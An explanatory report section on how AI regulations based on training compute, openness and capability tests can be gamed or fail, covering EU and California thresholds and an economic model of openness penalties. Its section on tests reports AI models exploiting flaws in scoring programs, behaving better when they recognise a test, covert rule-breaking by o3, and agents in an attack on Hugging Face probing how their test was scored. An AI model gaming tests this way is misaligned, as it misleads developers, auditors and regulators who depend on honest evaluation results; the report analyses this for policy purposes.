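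The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how both rules would apply to three invented models.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's? |
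|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 12 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

The developer of the largest model could get below California's threshold by training it on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, which would reduce its training compute to 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If this makes the model less capable, the rule has roughly served its purpose. It is gaming only if the developer keeps the capability and reduces just the compute that the law counts.

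A developer can keep a model capable while staying below a legal threshold for training compute. It can use better data or more efficient training methods. It can also let the model work longer on each question once it is in use, because that computing power isn't part of training. Training a small model to imitate a large one works too, if the law doesn't count the computing power used to train the large one. Splitting the training into stages would not help in California, because SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning.

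Most of these methods have an ordinary commercial purpose, so using them doesn't show that a developer was trying to avoid a rule. An unusual number of models just below a compute threshold would be better evidence. Economists look for the same pattern in reported incomes just below the start of a higher tax bracket. But developers rarely publish their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough to show a cluster.

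There is more evidence that companies tried to change the compute thresholds themselves. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that industry had sought higher thresholds in the AI Act, so that fewer models would count as advanced under the law. This open lobbying was manipulation only if the companies misled or outmanoeuvred the people who set the threshold, which the interviews don't establish.

A compute threshold can also fail when nobody is trying to avoid it. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable, because OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, where its spending produced larger improvements. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered only GPT-4.5, the less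 capable one.

The relationship between compute and capability weakened for reasons unrelated to regulation, so this was not an instance of Goodhart's law. Someone who saw only that a powerful new model was below the compute threshold might easily accuse its developer of gaming the rule.

The EU prepared for this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. But the Commission can use these powers well only if it knows what each model can do.

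### How a developer responds to an openness rule

The AI Act contains another threshold, this one for openness. It exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties if the developer makes the model open enough and does not charge for it. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how a developer would respond to a rule like this.

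In their model, a regulator announces how open an AI model must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty for models that fall short. A developer and a second company, which will adapt the AI model for a particular use, agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the AI model, and the second company decides how much to invest in improving it. Greater openness makes those improvements cheaper and gives the developer a better reputation, but leaves the developer less to charge for.

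Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would earn 10 from a closed model before any penalty, earn 7 from one that met a moderate standard of openness, and lose 1 on one that met a strict standard.

| Standard | Penalty | Developer's best response | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2 | Stay closed and pay | 8 |
| Moderate | 4 | Open the model just enough | 7 |
| Strict | 4 | Stay closed and pay | 6 |
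| Strict | 12 | Withdraw the model | 0 |

The regulator gets a more open model only in the second row. In the first and third, the developer pays the penalty and nothing else changes. In the last, the regulator loses the model altogether.

Qiu and colleagues derive the penalty at which the developer changes its mind. Let θ be the required openness, p the penalty, α₀ the model's performance when the developer finishes it and α₁ its performance after the second company has improved it. Let δ be the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε its reputational gain from openness and c the cost of running the model. The developer keeps the model closed if:

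p < θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁]

The right-hand side is what the developer would give up by complying. It rises with θ, so a stricter standard needs a larger penalty. It normally rises with performance too, because the developer of a better model has more revenue to lose. The developer of a strong model may therefore choose to pay a penalty that would persuade the developer of a weak one to open it.

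The rule can benefit both companies when the original model is weak, because the second company can improve it a lot and the extra revenue may compensate the developer for opening the model. When the original model is strong, a successful rule mostly transfers money from the developer to the second company.

These results depend on particular assumptions about costs, and the model represents openness as a single number. It also leaves out the possibility that an open AI model helps people do harm, which a real regulator would have to consider. Qiu and colleagues note that the most capable models tend to be closed, as their theory predicts, but developers may keep them closed for other reasons, including safety.

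In this model, the regulator sets its rule first and never revises it, so the developer can respond to the rule but can't influence it. That could change if a regulator followed two of the paper's recommendations, to adjust openness standards as AI models improve and to scale penalties to each model's performance. A developer that expected this would have a reason to make its AI model look weaker, much as the able firm holds back its output under the ratchet effect. The regulator would then need a measure of performance that the developer could not easily lower.

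### When the system games the test

The obvious alternative to counting operations is to test what a model can do. One widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

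A model cheats when, for example, it exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Counting that run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly. Discarding the run avoids both errors but leaves fewer results, mostly from the tasks that were hardest to cheat on.

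Suppose a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under one scoring method and covered under the other two. A developer that could choose between verifiers with different scoring methods could therefore choose whether the law applied to it, without altering the model or hiding any results. A regulator that uses such a test should set the scoring method before anyone sees the results.

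A newer problem is that a model may cheat on a test without its developer wanting it to. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better as a result. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test runs, but that some of the fall might have come from the model realising that it was being tested.

The AI system itself may be the one acting strategically, and its developer may be as mistaken about it as the regulator is. If so, some of the usual remedies become less effective. Fines and the threat of lawsuits give a company a reason to tell the truth, but an honest company can report only what its tests have shown. An independent auditor that runs the same tests will get the same misleading results.

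The attack on Hugging Face shows how far a system may go to game a test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. Nothing suggests that they were trying to influence a regulator or knew that one might see the results. But their behaviour could have misled a regulator if nobody had noticed it and the scores had gone into a safety report.

Regulators could compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary use, much as pollution can be compared on monitored and unmonitored days. This would work even if nobody knew how the model recognised a test. But the developer holds most of the records of ordinary use, so without legal access to them, the regulator would again have to rely on what the company chose to share.

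### Releases made to steer a regulator

No public evidence shows that a company has released an AI model to change the rule a regulator would choose. The Poisoned Apple effect has so far appeared only in simulations.

Wei and colleagues do not report that any of the experts they interviewed named such releases as a way in which industry influences policy. The nearest suggestion came from an economist at an American think tank, who thought that AI companies might copy Uber by breaking existing rules until regulators had to legalise what they were doing. This would be a clear case of acting before the rule is set, like building houses on a flood plain. But it works because many people come to use the product, whereas the Poisoned Apple effect requires that nobody does. The economist also gave no example of an AI company that had done this.

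Companies have moved first with safety policies. Some interviewees worried that Anthropic's policy and the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House in 2023 would set the agenda for later laws. Moving first could win companies a weaker standard, as it does in the model of Lutz and colleagues. But a law may also resemble a company's policy because the policy was sensible and lawmakers had little else to work from. Wei and colleagues say that self-regulation is often beneficial.

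To document a strategic release, an investigator would need company records from before the release that discuss how the regulator would react, and evidence that the regulator changed its rule because of the release. Timing alone would prove little, since developers release models every few months and nearly always have a commercial reason. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Until recently there were few AI rules to influence, and companies mostly record their reasons for a release in internal messages, which outsiders see only through a leak, a lawsuit or an official investigation.
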